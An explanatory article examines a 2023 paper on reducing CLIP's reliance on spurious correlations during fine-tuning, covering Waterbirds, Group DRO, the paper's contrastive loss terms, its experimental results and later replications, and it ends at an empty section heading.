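# Mitigating spurious correlations in multimodal models during fine-tuning: the 2023 paper by Yu Yang, Baharan Mirzasoleiman and coauthors

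## Spurious correlations, CLIP and the aim of the paper

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a class label and a feature that tends to occur with the class in the data but is not part of what defines it. For example, photographs of waterbirds usually show water, so a model trained on them may learn to recognise the water instead of the bird. Such a model will do well on typical photographs but fail on one of a duck on a lawn. The water in this example is a spurious attribute. Shortcut learning is the more general tendency of trained models to rely on cues that work on the training data and fail elsewhere.

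In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to reduce reliance on spurious correlations in CLIP, a model released by OpenAI in 2021 that matches images with text. Their method describes the misleading feature in words and uses that description during fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained model to a narrower task.

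### The Waterbirds example

The standard test case comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut the birds out of an existing collection of photographs and sorted the species into waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) and landbirds (everything else). Then they pasted each bird onto a new background, which was an ocean or lake for water and a bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The background is a spurious attribute by construction, since the species alone determines the class.

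| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Each of the four cells is a group, made up of all the examples that share a class and a value of the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any group.

Suppose a model ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water and "landbird" whenever it is land. It correctly classifies the 3,498 landbirds on land and the 1,057 waterbirds on water, which together make up 95% of the 4,795 training images. Judged by this average alone, it would seem a decent bird classifier. But it misclassifies all 56 waterbirds on land and all 184 landbirds on water, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

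In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. The background-only model would score 50% on that set. But the usual "average accuracy" on Waterbirds, which Yang and colleagues also report, weights each group by its share of the training set, where most birds appear against the expected background. This weighting brings the same model back to 95%. The validation set, which researchers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training, has the same even split as the test set. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning for the worst group would be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set, which is what most practitioners would have.

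Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give a common definition of a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. This fits Waterbirds badly, because the background predicts the label for 95% of the training images. The definition only makes sense for the wider world, where a bird's species doesn't depend on its background.

### Why training favours the background

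Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average loss over all training examples, where the loss measures how far a prediction is from the correct label. The 56 waterbirds on land are only 1.2% of those examples, so a model can fail on them with little increase in the average loss.

That explains why a model trained with ERM can keep using the shortcut, but not why it would do so instead of learning to recognise the birds, which would lower its average loss further. The explanation also depends on how quickly the network learns each feature. If it learns the background first, little loss remains to drive it to learn the bird.

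Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023) worked this out for a simplified case in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*. (Yu Yang and Baharan Mirzasoleiman are coauthors of both papers.) Each artificial image has three patches. One contains the core feature, which has strength *c* and always agrees with the label. Another contains the spurious feature, which has strength *s* and agrees with the label in a fraction *a* of the training examples. The third is noise. The network has two layers and a cubic activation function, and gradient descent trains it from random initial weights in many small steps.

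At each step the network's alignment with a feature, call it x, grows by an amount proportional to A·x², where A depends on the feature. Every example pushes the core feature in the same direction, so its A is at most c³, up to factors that the analysis sets aside. With the spurious feature, the examples where cue and label agree push one way and the rest push back. What remains is a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1, and its A is at least s³(2a − 1). So the network learns the spurious feature first whenever

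c³ < s³(2a − 1).

On Waterbirds, a is 0.95 and the bracket is 0.9, which has a cube root of about 0.965. The model therefore learns the background faster than the core feature if the core feature is less than about 96.5% as strong. The threshold falls to 79% when a is 0.75. When a is 0.5, the two pushes cancel, which is why Deng and colleagues propose starting training on a small balanced subset.

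The squared term lets the feature with the larger A get far ahead. If the steps are treated as continuous, x rises sharply at a time proportional to 1/A. Suppose the spurious feature has twice the A of the core feature and the same starting value. When the spurious alignment takes off, the core alignment has only doubled from a tiny random number. At that stage the network's answer follows the spurious feature, so its average accuracy equals the share of examples on which cue and label agree, and its worst-group accuracy is zero, as for the background-only model above.

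The exact figure of 96.5% should not be taken very seriously. The inequality is a sufficient condition that comes from comparing bounds. If c exceeds s, the core feature comes first, and between 96.5% and 100% the bounds don't determine which feature does. The theorem also assumes that the core feature is much weaker than the spurious one, and there is no known way to measure c and s in a photograph.

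The qualitative pattern has more support. Chapter 6 of Yang's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Data-efficient and Robust Deep Learning from Large Vision and Language Data*, sets out the same theory, and chapter 5 gives a second analysis, for a different two-layer network. In that analysis the strengths are squared rather than cubed, which would put the crossover near 94.9% with balanced classes and the same 95%. Yang also trained a small network on coloured handwritten digits, where most examples of each digit share a colour. Early in training, the network's output depended almost entirely on the colour.

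Older results from Sagawa and colleagues suggest the same for real photographs. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds with ERM, starting from pre-trained weights. After one pass through the data, its accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, very close to that of a model using only the background. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly and reached 60.0% on the worst group of the test set.

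All of this concerns networks that learn from class labels, and the theorem covers only a small network trained from scratch. CLIP learned from captions at a much larger scale, so it may not pick up the same shortcuts. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, few men have blond hair, and Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model for classifying hair colour had only 41.1% accuracy on its worst group. CLIP showed no such drop for blond men, so Yang and colleagues left the dataset out of their results. *From What to How* (2025) also found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, but still found that CLIP sometimes failed because of them. The theory therefore gives good reason to look for shortcuts in CLIP, but it doesn't reliably predict which ones CLIP has learned.

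### Group DRO and the need for labels

The best-known remedy is group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which computes the average loss separately for each group and trains the model to minimise the largest of these averages. A model that fails on a group of 56 images therefore does badly on this objective, even if its average loss over the whole training set is low.

A large network can fit every training image, which brings the loss near zero in every group and leaves group DRO with nothing to improve. Sagawa and colleagues devote much of their paper to this problem. Group DRO works well only if something stops the network from fitting the training data perfectly, such as a heavy penalty on large weights or an early end to training. With one pass through Waterbirds, it reached 86.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 6.7% for ERM under the same conditions.

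The other drawback is the labelling work. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so someone must know in advance which attribute is misleading and then mark it in each image. The way Waterbirds was constructed provides these labels automatically, but for other datasets someone has to add them.

### How CLIP works

CLIP may offer a way around that labelling, because it already connects images with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. The model has two encoders, one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a text. Each encoder ends in a projection layer, a single linear map that carries these numbers into a shared space. The angle between an image and a text in that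 space measures how well they match.

Training proceeds in batches of N image-text pairs. CLIP computes the similarity S(j,k) between every image j and every text k, which gives N² values, and only N of them belong to real pairs. The loss for image j is

−log [ exp(S(j,j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(S(j,k)/τ) ],

where the sum runs over all the texts in the batch and τ, the temperature, is a learned number that controls how sharply differences in similarity count. The loss is small when the image lies much closer to its own text than to the others. A mirror-image term compares each text with all the images, and the full loss averages the two. This is what "contrastive" means: training pulls real pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each image had 32,767 wrong texts to stand apart from.

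Any image feature that helps to pick out the right caption lowers this loss, even if it isn't part of the object the caption names. Water, for example, helps a good deal with captions about pelicans.

CLIP can classify images without further training. The user writes a text for each class, such as "A photo of a waterbird", and each image is assigned to the class whose text is closest to it in CLIP's embedding space. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Radford and colleagues raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points by using a sentence instead of the bare class name, and by another 3.5 points by averaging over 80 different sentences. Yang and colleagues use the same 80 sentences.

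Fine-tuning can keep the same loss, using each image's label in a sentence template as its caption. This is plain contrastive fine-tuning, listed among the paper's baselines as "Fine-tuned CLIP". It is an awkward fit for a dataset with two classes, because a batch will contain many waterbirds, and for each one the loss counts the other waterbirds' captions as wrong answers even though they describe the same class.

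### Who wrote the paper, and why fine-tuning

Yu Yang, the first author, was a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), advised by Mirzasoleiman. Mirzasoleiman leads UCLA's BigML group and says her main interest is improving the quality of large datasets, using theoretically rigorous methods to select the data that most help models learn efficiently and robustly. Besmira Nushi and Hamid Palangi worked at Microsoft Research.

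The paper shares that programme's goal more than its technique. Yang's dissertation presents it last, after several methods that choose or reweight training examples. Some of these pick small training subsets to reduce computation, one discards examples that an attacker has planted, and two rebalance the data against spurious correlations. The CLIP paper instead adds terms to the loss, and it contains no theorems, unlike the group's theoretical work on spurious features.

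Yang and colleagues give two main reasons for intervening during fine-tuning. The first is the amount of computing that pretraining requires. According to Radford and colleagues, the largest Vision Transformer version of CLIP took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors, or about 3,000 processor-days, and the largest ResNet version took more than three times that. Few people who adapt CLIP to their own tasks could repeat such a run to remove one bad association. Yang and colleagues freeze both encoders and train only the projection layers, a tiny part of the model.

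Their second reason is that whoever trains a general model cannot foresee every harmful correlation, because which ones do harm depends on the domain. This would be true whatever computing cost. A link between road accidents and emergency vehicles, for example, matters to hardly anyone except someone building an accident detector. Fine-tuning data can also introduce its own correlations, as Waterbirds does by design. The researchers add that an organisation may lack the labelled data for a specialised model, or may prefer to maintain one general model and repair it where it fails.

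Group DRO can also be used during fine-tuning, but it still requires group labels. Yang and colleagues wanted to replace most of that labelling work with a description of the attribute in language and a human judgement about whether it is really spurious. They aimed to improve accuracy on images that lack the spurious attribute and, when the attribute is present, to have the model base its prediction on the object itself.

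## How the method finds and suppresses spurious attributes

The method first searches for attributes on which CLIP's accuracy depends, then adds terms to the fine-tuning loss that separate a chosen attribute from the class. Waterbirds needs only the second step because its spurious attribute, the background, is already known.

### Searching for attributes

The search follows two earlier papers that Besmira Nushi also worked on. Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018), in *Towards Accountable AI*, combined observations from people and from the system itself to describe when a system fails, and tried this on an image-captioning program. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, did something similar for image classifiers with a tool called Barlow. Barlow takes visual features from a separate network and fits a small decision tree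 that uses them to predict which images the classifier will get wrong. Among images that a standard ResNet-50 labelled as Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog, 20.9% belonged to another class. The figure was 31.8% among those where the feature for a dog collar was weak.

Barlow's features have no names, so someone has to work out what each one represents from heatmaps and altered images. When Singla and colleagues asked 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft to inspect two sets of images each, four could not describe the features for one of their sets.

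Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from a list of object names. They take the names from Visual Genome, a collection of images with detailed annotations, and remove any that are also classes in the fine-tuning data. Then they search the fine-tuning images for the remaining objects using OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary detector, which can look for any object the user names without a fixed list of categories.

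For each attribute s, they compute the accuracy discrepancy on a set of images D:

δ(D, s) = acc(D | s = 1) − acc(D | s = 0).

The method subtracts the model's accuracy on images without the attribute from its accuracy on images with it. A large positive difference means the model does much worse when the attribute is missing.

On ImageNet, the researchers compute the discrepancy separately for each class. Pooling classes can hide most of a model's dependence on a spurious attribute, as it does with the background in Waterbirds. Before fine-tuning, CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder correctly classifies 91.6% of waterbirds on water and 59.0% on land, so the discrepancy for water is 33 percentage points. For landbirds, the accuracy is 44.9% on water and 93.4% on land, which gives −49 points. Pooling the two classes in the proportions of the training set gives 84.7% on water and 92.9% on land,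 a discrepancy of only −8 points.

The researchers take the five attributes with the largest discrepancies in each class, rank these across all classes and inspect the top of the list. They use ImageNet's training images for this, because the validation set has only 50 images per class.

The ranking doesn't account for how many errors an attribute explains. Singla and colleagues considered this as well as the error rate, and in one evaluation they counted a failure pattern as valid only if it covered more than 20% of the errors in its group. The accuracy discrepancy has no such condition, so an attribute that is missing from a dozen images could rank first, either by chance or because of a real effect that hardly matters overall.

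### Judging the candidates

An attribute with a large discrepancy isn't necessarily spurious. A model may do worse on taxis that aren't yellow, for example, but yellow is a legitimate clue to a taxi. Singla and colleagues call a feature "overemphasized" when it is causally connected with the class but the model relies on it too much. Their own example is a classifier that tends to miss purses without a buckle.

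A person must decide whether each attribute is spurious or a legitimate part of the class. They can use their knowledge of the subject or a tool such as Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the image regions that contributed most to a prediction. People seem able to make such judgements. For example, one practitioner in the Barlow study noticed that a feature for recognising seat belts looked like a hair detector. This takes much less work than labelling for group DRO, since it requires one decision per attribute instead of one label per image.

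It is harder to tell whether the attribute itself causes the difference in accuracy, because pacifiers photographed without a baby, for example, may also have unusual shapes or take up less of the picture. Barlow has the same weakness, and Singla and colleagues suggest testing such explanations by making specific changes to the images and checking whether the predictions change.

The person also sees only the attributes the search finds. Yang and colleagues point out that an object detector may miss factors such as lighting and contrast. They suggest recording contrast, blur, lighting and camera angle separately and checking the model's accuracy against those too. The search also misses spurious attributes that are themselves class names, because those names are removed. ImageNet has classes for both pencil sharpeners and pencil cases, so if CLIP recognised sharpeners by the pencil cases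 next to them, the search would not detect this.

### What the search found in ImageNet

For pretrained CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, Yang and colleagues list five spurious correlations that they believe were previously unknown:

| Class | Class that CLIP confuses it with | Spurious attribute | Accuracy discrepancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby pacifier | Water bottle | Baby | 62.1 |
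| Can opener | Letter opener | Can | 45.2 |
| Eraser | Pencil case | Hand | 18.5 |
| Whistle | Padlock | Ring | 15.2 |
| Pencil sharpener | Pencil case | Pencil | 8.37 |

The paper gives three figures for the gap in CLIP's accuracy between pacifier images with and without babies: 62.1% in the list of findings, 69.1% in the description of the datasets and 69.2% in the discussion of the results. The last figure comes from the validation set, where CLIP's accuracy on pacifiers without babies was 30.8%. The two add up to 100%, so CLIP must have correctly classified every validation image with a baby. The class has only 50 validation images, so a single image can shift such a figure by two points or more, and a difference of seven points from the training images is unsurprising. The 69.1% is probably a slip, but the effect is very large by any of these figures.

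The researchers explain this by saying that babies and pacifiers often appear together in ImageNet. That can't be quite right for pretrained CLIP, which learned from images and text on the internet, although the pairing is probably common there too.

The class names may also play a part. Three of the five attributes are words in the name of the class: *baby* pacifier, *can* opener and *pencil* sharpener. A picture with a baby in it might match the sentence "A photo of a baby pacifier" better because of the word "baby". Changing the class name to "pacifier" would be an easy way to check, but the researchers don't report trying it. If the discrepancy shrank, renaming the class would fix some of the problem without fine-tuning.

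### The added loss terms

Once someone has judged an attribute to be spurious, the second stage begins. Yang and colleagues keep CLIP's original contrastive loss and add terms that all use one formula, which they call cross-group representation similarity. For an example i, the formula needs a set of positives, which should lie close to i, and a set of negatives, which should lie far from it. The loss for i and one of its positives p is

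−log [ exp(S(i,p)/τ) / ( Σₘ exp(S(i,m)/τ) + Σₙ exp(S(i,n)/τ) ) ],

where S is the similarity, τ is the temperature, m runs over all the positives and n over all the negatives. Each term averages this over the examples in the batch and their positives.

Suppose τ is 0.1, with one positive at similarity 0.8 and one negative at similarity 0.7. The fraction is e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁷), or 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the negative's similarity falls to 0.3, the loss drops to about 0.007. The gradient with respect to the negative's similarity also becomes about 40 times smaller, so training concentrates on the negatives that are still close.

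When an example has several positives, the loss can't reach zero because all of them appear in the denominator. With P positives, the loss approaches its lower limit of log P when the positives are all equally similar to the example and the negatives are far away. Minimizing the loss therefore makes the positives more similar to the example and evens out those similarities.

Four terms have this form. The image class term treats images with the same label as positives and images with other labels as negatives. The text class term does the same with sentences, so the embeddings of different templates containing the word "waterbird" are pulled together and pushed away from those containing "landbird". The spurious image and text terms define positives and negatives by the spurious attribute instead. All four terms compare images with images or text with text, so only CLIP's original loss connects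 images to text.

The paper's complete loss is the unweighted sum of the original loss and the four terms. The researchers mainly report two variants, each of which leaves out one term. Both use the original loss and the two class terms. The language variant adds the spurious text term, and the image variant adds the spurious image term.

### How the spurious terms group examples

The paper gives two conflicting descriptions of the spurious terms. In the formal definition, the positives are all examples in the batch with the same spurious attribute, whatever their class. The accompanying prose instead groups examples by both class and attribute, so the terms pull waterbirds on water together and push them away from waterbirds on land and all landbirds.

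Take an image of a waterbird on water. The image terms move the other images in its batch as follows:

| Other image | Class term | Spurious term (formal definition) | Spurious term (prose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | Closer | Closer | Closer |
| Waterbird on land | Closer | Away | Away |
| Landbird on water | Away | Closer | Away |
| Landbird on land | Away | Away | Away |

The text terms do the same to sentences. For this image's caption, the text class term pulls other waterbird sentences closer and pushes landbird sentences away. The spurious text term pushes away sentences paired with a land background. Whether it pulls landbird sentences paired with water closer also depends on which description is right.

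Under the formal definition, the spurious image term would pull landbirds on water towards waterbirds on water. This would group the images by background and bring the two classes together where the background is misleading. The version in the paper's prose makes more sense, because both terms then push landbirds on water away from waterbirds. Landbirds on water are the group on which CLIP with a ResNet-50 does worst before fine-tuning.

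Chapter 7 of Yang's dissertation repeats both descriptions unchanged, so it doesn't settle the question. The conference version links to a code repository, and anyone reproducing the method should check the grouping there before relying on the equations.

Even in the version described in prose, the spurious term pushes waterbirds on land away from waterbirds on water, while the class term pulls them together. This separation is surprising in a method for reducing reliance on the background, because a model that ignored the background would place the two groups side by side.

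The conflict affects few pairs of images. A random batch of 100 from the Waterbirds training set would contain about 73 landbirds on land, 22 waterbirds on water, 4 landbirds on water and 1 waterbird on land. The two terms conflict over only one image for each waterbird on water, but over all 22 other waterbirds for the one on land, and the model most needs to improve on these rare images. The paper has no theory of how the terms balance, so only experiments can show whether the combination works.

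Neither the paper nor the dissertation gives the sentences used in the spurious text term. The templates that the paper does show, such as "A photo of a {label}, a type of bird", contain only the class name. With these, a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land could have identical captions, which no loss can separate, so the sentences must also mention the attribute. They might describe combinations, such as "a waterbird on water", which would fit the definition of the term. Or they might contrast the word "water" with the word "waterbird", which would fit the introduction's statement that the method decorrelates spurious attributes from class names in language.

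### What each variant requires

The image variant needs a label on every training image showing whether the attribute is present. Group DRO needs the same labels, so this variant saves no labelling work. Yang and colleagues recommend it when such labels already exist and offer the language variant for when they don't. Their implementation of the text terms uses templates instead of individual training examples, and someone who knows the attribute's name can write the templates without looking at any images.

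Both variants still need someone to judge that the attribute is spurious. In the experiments, both also used group labels in the validation set to decide when to stop training.

The detector could perhaps supply the labels for the image variant, since it has already marked which images contain each object. The researchers seem to have done something like this, because they trained the image variant on ImageNet's can openers, and ImageNet doesn't label images for the presence of cans. But they also say the image variant needs reliable labels, and a detector will make mistakes.

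Both variants keep the encoders frozen, so the trained projection layers can strengthen, weaken or mix the features that the encoders already compute, but they can't create new ones. If the encoder barely represents the can opener in a picture, giving less weight to the can won't make the opener easier to detect. Freezing the encoders also saves computation, and in preliminary experiments Yang and colleagues found that it improved average and worst-group accuracy on all the datasets they studied.

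A toy example shows how a loss on sentences could change the way CLIP classifies images. Let the shared space have three directions, one each for waterbird features, landbird features and water. Suppose that the text "waterbird" lies at (0.6, 0, 0.8), because captions about waterbirds often accompany pictures of water, and that "landbird" lies at (0, 1, 0). An image of a landbird on water, at (0, 0.6, 0.8), has a similarity of 0.64 with "waterbird" and 0.60 with "landbird", so CLIP misclassifies it. If training moves the text "waterbird" away from water to (0.8, 0, 0.6) without moving the image, the similarity between them falls to 0.48, and CLIP classifies the image correctly.

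This works only if CLIP's embedding of the word "water" points in the same direction as its embeddings of pictures of water. If CLIP hasn't learned what an attribute looks like, moving the class text away from the attribute's name will leave the visual shortcut in place. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but think CLIP has probably learned babies, water and land well. They suggest the image variant for rarer or field-specific attributes.

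That restriction is awkward because Yang and coauthors intervened during fine-tuning partly to address harmful correlations that differ between fields. A hospital might find that its model relies on a mark left by one type of scanner, which CLIP can't link to any word. The hospital would then have to go back to labelling images.

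## What the experiments show about group robustness

Yang and colleagues tested their method mainly on Waterbirds, using two versions of CLIP, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and one with ViT-L/14@336px, a larger Vision Transformer (ViT) that takes 336-by-336-pixel images. They compared both variants of the method with the untouched model and with three other ways of training the projection layers.

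| Model | ResNet-50 average | ResNet-50 worst group | ResNet-50 worst-group AIoU | ViT average | ViT worst group | ViT worst-group AIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched CLIP | 90.8% | 44.9% | 0.479 | 88.5% | 34.0% | 0.551 |
| Plain contrastive fine-tuning | 81.3% | 77.1% | 0.128 | 97.2% | 89.7% | 0.697 |
| ERM | 93.5% | 54.4% | 0.139 | 96.8% | 58.1% | 0.680 |
| Group DRO | 83.3% | 73.7% | 0.274 | 94.1% | 90.8% | 0.644 |
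| Language variant | 84.7% | 77.5% | 0.499 | 97.1% | 89.7% | 0.711 |
| Image variant | 83.2% | 77.5% | 0.587 | 96.9% | 90.5% | 0.709 |

AIoU is a score for heatmaps, explained below.

The abstract reports worst-group accuracy 23 points above ERM with ResNet-50 and 32 points above it with the ViT, at the same average accuracy. The table shows both gains, from 54.4% to 77.5% with ResNet-50 and from 58.1% to 90.5% with the ViT. But only the ViT keeps its average accuracy. With ResNet-50, the average drops from 93.5% for ERM to between 83.2% and 84.7% for the two variants, a loss of about nine or ten points.

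ERM is also the weakest of the fine-tuned baselines on the worst group. Plain contrastive fine-tuning, which uses no information about backgrounds in training, reaches 77.1% with ResNet-50 and 89.7% with the ViT. The method's lead over it is 0.4 points with ResNet-50 and at most 0.8 with the ViT. The worst groups in the test set contain 2,255 landbirds on water and 642 waterbirds on land, so these leads amount to about nine and five images. Sampling error for groups of this size is around one percentage point, and the paper reports no spread over repeated runs. The method's two-to-three-point advantage in average accuracy with ResNet-50 is easier to believe. Most of the worst-group improvement over ERM therefore seems to come from keeping CLIP's original loss, and Yang and colleagues don't discuss why that loss works so well here.

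For every fine-tuned model, the researchers used the validation set's group labels to keep the version with the highest worst-group accuracy. This treats all the methods equally, but the experiments don't show how well the language variant would work for someone who knows only the attribute's name. That person's validation set would probably also be skewed, like the one in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), where only 13 of the 1,199 Waterbirds images show waterbirds on land. With so few images, each one changes that group's accuracy by almost eight percentage points.

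### What the heatmap scores measure

Accuracy doesn't show which part of a picture a model uses, so Yang and colleagues introduced a second measure, adjusted intersection-over-union (AIoU). It takes the Grad-CAM heatmap M for a class and the bounding box B around the object, and computes their overlap:

IoU(M, B) = Σ min(M, B) / Σ max(M, B),

where both sums run over all the pixels. The overlap is large when the heatmap is strong inside the box and weak outside it. The heatmap for a wrong class might cover the object just as well, so the final score compares the two:

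AIoU = IoU(true class) / [IoU(true class) + largest IoU of any other class].

The score is 0.5 when the heatmaps for the true class and its closest rival cover the object equally well, because the two terms in the denominator are then equal. Waterbirds has only two classes, so a score above 0.5 means that the heatmap for the correct bird type covers the bird better than the heatmap for the other type.

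"Worst-group AIoU" is the score on the group with the lowest accuracy, which for ResNet-50 is landbirds on water. There the two variants score 0.499 and 0.587, far above ERM and plain contrastive fine-tuning. The researchers take this as evidence that their model is more often right for the right reasons. The ResNet-50 scores for all four groups suggest a narrower conclusion:

| Model | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
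|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched CLIP | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.541 | 0.537 |
| Plain contrastive fine-tuning | 0.098 | 0.128 | 0.929 | 0.885 |
| ERM | 0.187 | 0.139 | 0.920 | 0.919 |
| Group DRO | 0.219 | 0.274 | 0.800 | 0.741 |
| Language variant | 0.460 | 0.499 | 0.788 | 0.764 |
| Image variant | 0.601 | 0.587 | 0.714 | 0.715 |

For ERM and plain contrastive fine-tuning, the scores differ much more by bird type than by background. With plain contrastive fine-tuning, landbirds score slightly worse on land than on water, whereas they should score much better on land if water were drawing the heatmap away from them.

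The "waterbird" heatmap may fall on the bird in nearly every picture and the "landbird" heatmap elsewhere, whatever the species, though Yang and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. A two-class model could produce this pattern by detecting waterbirds and treating everything else as a landbird. If the heatmaps didn't depend on the species, the scores of landbirds and waterbirds on the same background would add up to 1. They add up to 1.03 on land and 1.01 on water for plain contrastive fine-tuning, and to 1.11 and 1.06 for ERM. The sums are about 1.25 for the language variant and 1.3 for the image variant, so the method seems to make the heatmaps depend more on the species.

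AIoU alone therefore can't show whether a model relies on the background. With the ViT, ERM has a better worst-group AIoU than group DRO, although its accuracy on that group is 33 points lower. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) gives more direct evidence by comparing how closely different patches of an image match the text. In all four Waterbirds groups, the background patches rank above the bird.

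### What the ablation leaves open

Yang and colleagues also trained the ResNet-50 model with other combinations of the added loss terms. Every run includes CLIP's original loss.

| Added terms | Average | Worst group | Worst-group AIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain contrastive fine-tuning) | 81.3% | 77.1% | 0.128 |
| All four | 86.9% | 78.2% | 0.281 |
| Both class terms and spurious image term (image variant) | 83.2% | 77.5% | 0.587 |
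| Both class terms and spurious text term (language variant) | 84.7% | 77.5% | 0.499 |
| Text class and spurious image terms | 83.8% | 72.0% | 0.310 |
| Text class and spurious text terms | 88.0% | 75.1% | 0.493 |
| Image class and spurious image terms | 86.8% | 76.1% | 0.461 |

The full loss has the best worst-group accuracy and higher average accuracy than both variants. But its heatmap score (AIoU) for landbirds on water is only 0.281, so the choice between versions depends on how much one trusts AIoU.

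Removing the image class term lowers worst-group accuracy by 5.5 points for the image variant and 2.4 points for the language variant. The researchers conclude that the spurious terms are effective only when combined with this term. Every run that lacks one of the class terms has lower worst-group accuracy than plain contrastive fine-tuning.

No run keeps both class terms and drops both spurious terms. This comparison matters most for the paper's main idea because it would show what separating the spurious attribute adds. Without it, the better heatmaps could come entirely from the class terms, which don't involve the background. The run would have needed little compute, since the method trains only the projection layers.

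### Pacifiers and can openers

On ImageNet, the researchers fine-tuned the ResNet-50 model on two classes at a time, starting with baby pacifiers and water bottles. The language variant raised worst-group accuracy from 30.8% to 96.2%. ERM also reached 96.2%, while group DRO reached 93.1% and plain contrastive fine-tuning 91.7%. But the language variant had the best worst-group AIoU, 0.645 against 0.454 for ERM.

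With 50 images per class, a score of 96.2% is possible only if the group has 26 images and the model gets 25 of them right. ERM and the language variant each made one mistake, so this test can't distinguish them. Both have an average accuracy of 94.9%, which is lower than their worst-group accuracy and would be impossible if the two figures covered the same images. Presumably the average includes the water bottles, while the worst group was chosen only from the pacifiers.

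The method failed on the second pair, can openers and letter openers. CLIP without fine-tuning had 86.4% average accuracy and 75.0% worst-group accuracy. The language variant lowered these to 73.9% and 68.0%, and the image variant to 75.7% and 72.0%. Worst-group AIoU also fell, from 0.464 to about 0.35.

Yang and colleagues give several reasons. The shapes of can openers vary a lot, and the training data contain too few of the unusual kinds. A can in the picture may have hidden this problem by helping the model recognize unusual openers. ImageNet's labels also contain errors. The metal parts of cans and openers look alike, which makes it hard to suppress one without the other.

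These reasons explain why the method might not help, but they don't explain as well why accuracy fell below that of the untouched model. Plain contrastive fine-tuning and ERM also dropped to 68.0% on the worst group, so the spurious terms are probably not the main cause. There was also less to repair than the search had suggested, because a worst-group accuracy of 75.0% allows a gap of at most 25 points, not 45.2. The researchers don't report trying to fix the correlations they found for erasers, whistles and pencil sharpeners.

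### Tests by other researchers

You, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, tested two versions of the method on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift. MetaShift is a set of cat and dog pictures in which the cats are mostly indoors and the dogs mostly outdoors. They used the same two image encoders, trained only the projection layer and also selected models by worst-group validation accuracy. They call the two versions S-CS and S-CL without defining either name. S-CS has the same Waterbirds scores as the image variant with ResNet-50, so S-CL is presumably the language variant. These are the worst-group accuracies:

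| Dataset and encoder | Untouched CLIP | ERM | Group DRO | S-CS | S-CL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 44.9% | 45.6% | 75.1% | 77.5% | 75.2% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 65.8% | 52.8% | 84.1% | 75.2% | 75.6% |
| MetaShift, ResNet-50 | 79.5% | 73.9% | 83.2% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Waterbirds, ViT | 54.4% | 57.9% | 90.8% | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| CelebA, ViT | 70.6% | 23.3% | 88.3% | 86.1% | 87.8% |
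| MetaShift, ViT | 89.3% | 89.2% | 93.9% | 92.3% | 93.1% |

Both versions beat ERM in every row, so the improvement over ordinary training isn't limited to Waterbirds. Group DRO leads in five of the six rows, though some of its leads are tiny. On MetaShift with the ViT, the difference between group DRO and S-CS is one image out of the 65 test images of cats outdoors. But on CelebA with ResNet-50, group DRO is more than eight points ahead.

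Yang and colleagues list both the image and language variants among the methods that need group labels in training, but only the image variant does. The language variant belongs with the methods they call semi-supervised, which use group labels only for validation.

The size of the gain over ERM depends heavily on how researchers set up ERM. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, ERM's worst-group accuracy is 54.4% in the original paper, 45.6% in the tests by You and colleagues, and 7.9% in Zhang and Ré's *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022). Average accuracy is about 94% in all three. Zhang and Ré trained a new linear classifier on CLIP's frozen features, while You and colleagues trained CLIP's own projection layer. When Zhang and Ré used ERM to train an adapter (a small two-layer network), worst-group accuracy was 60.8%. Against Zhang and Ré's two baselines, the method's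 23-point gain could have been 70 points or 17. With the ViT, the three papers' results are closer, at 58.1%, 57.9% and 65.9%.

Other papers have reused the lowest figure. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) state in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* that they took it from Zhang and Ré. It also appears in *Project-Probe-Aggregate* by Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), beside 24 scores for S-CS and S-CL. After rounding, 23 of those scores match the ones from You and colleagues, so they were almost certainly copied rather than measured again. In that table, the apparent 70-point lead of S-CS over ERM on Waterbirds comes from comparing numbers from different experiments.

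### Methods that need fewer labels

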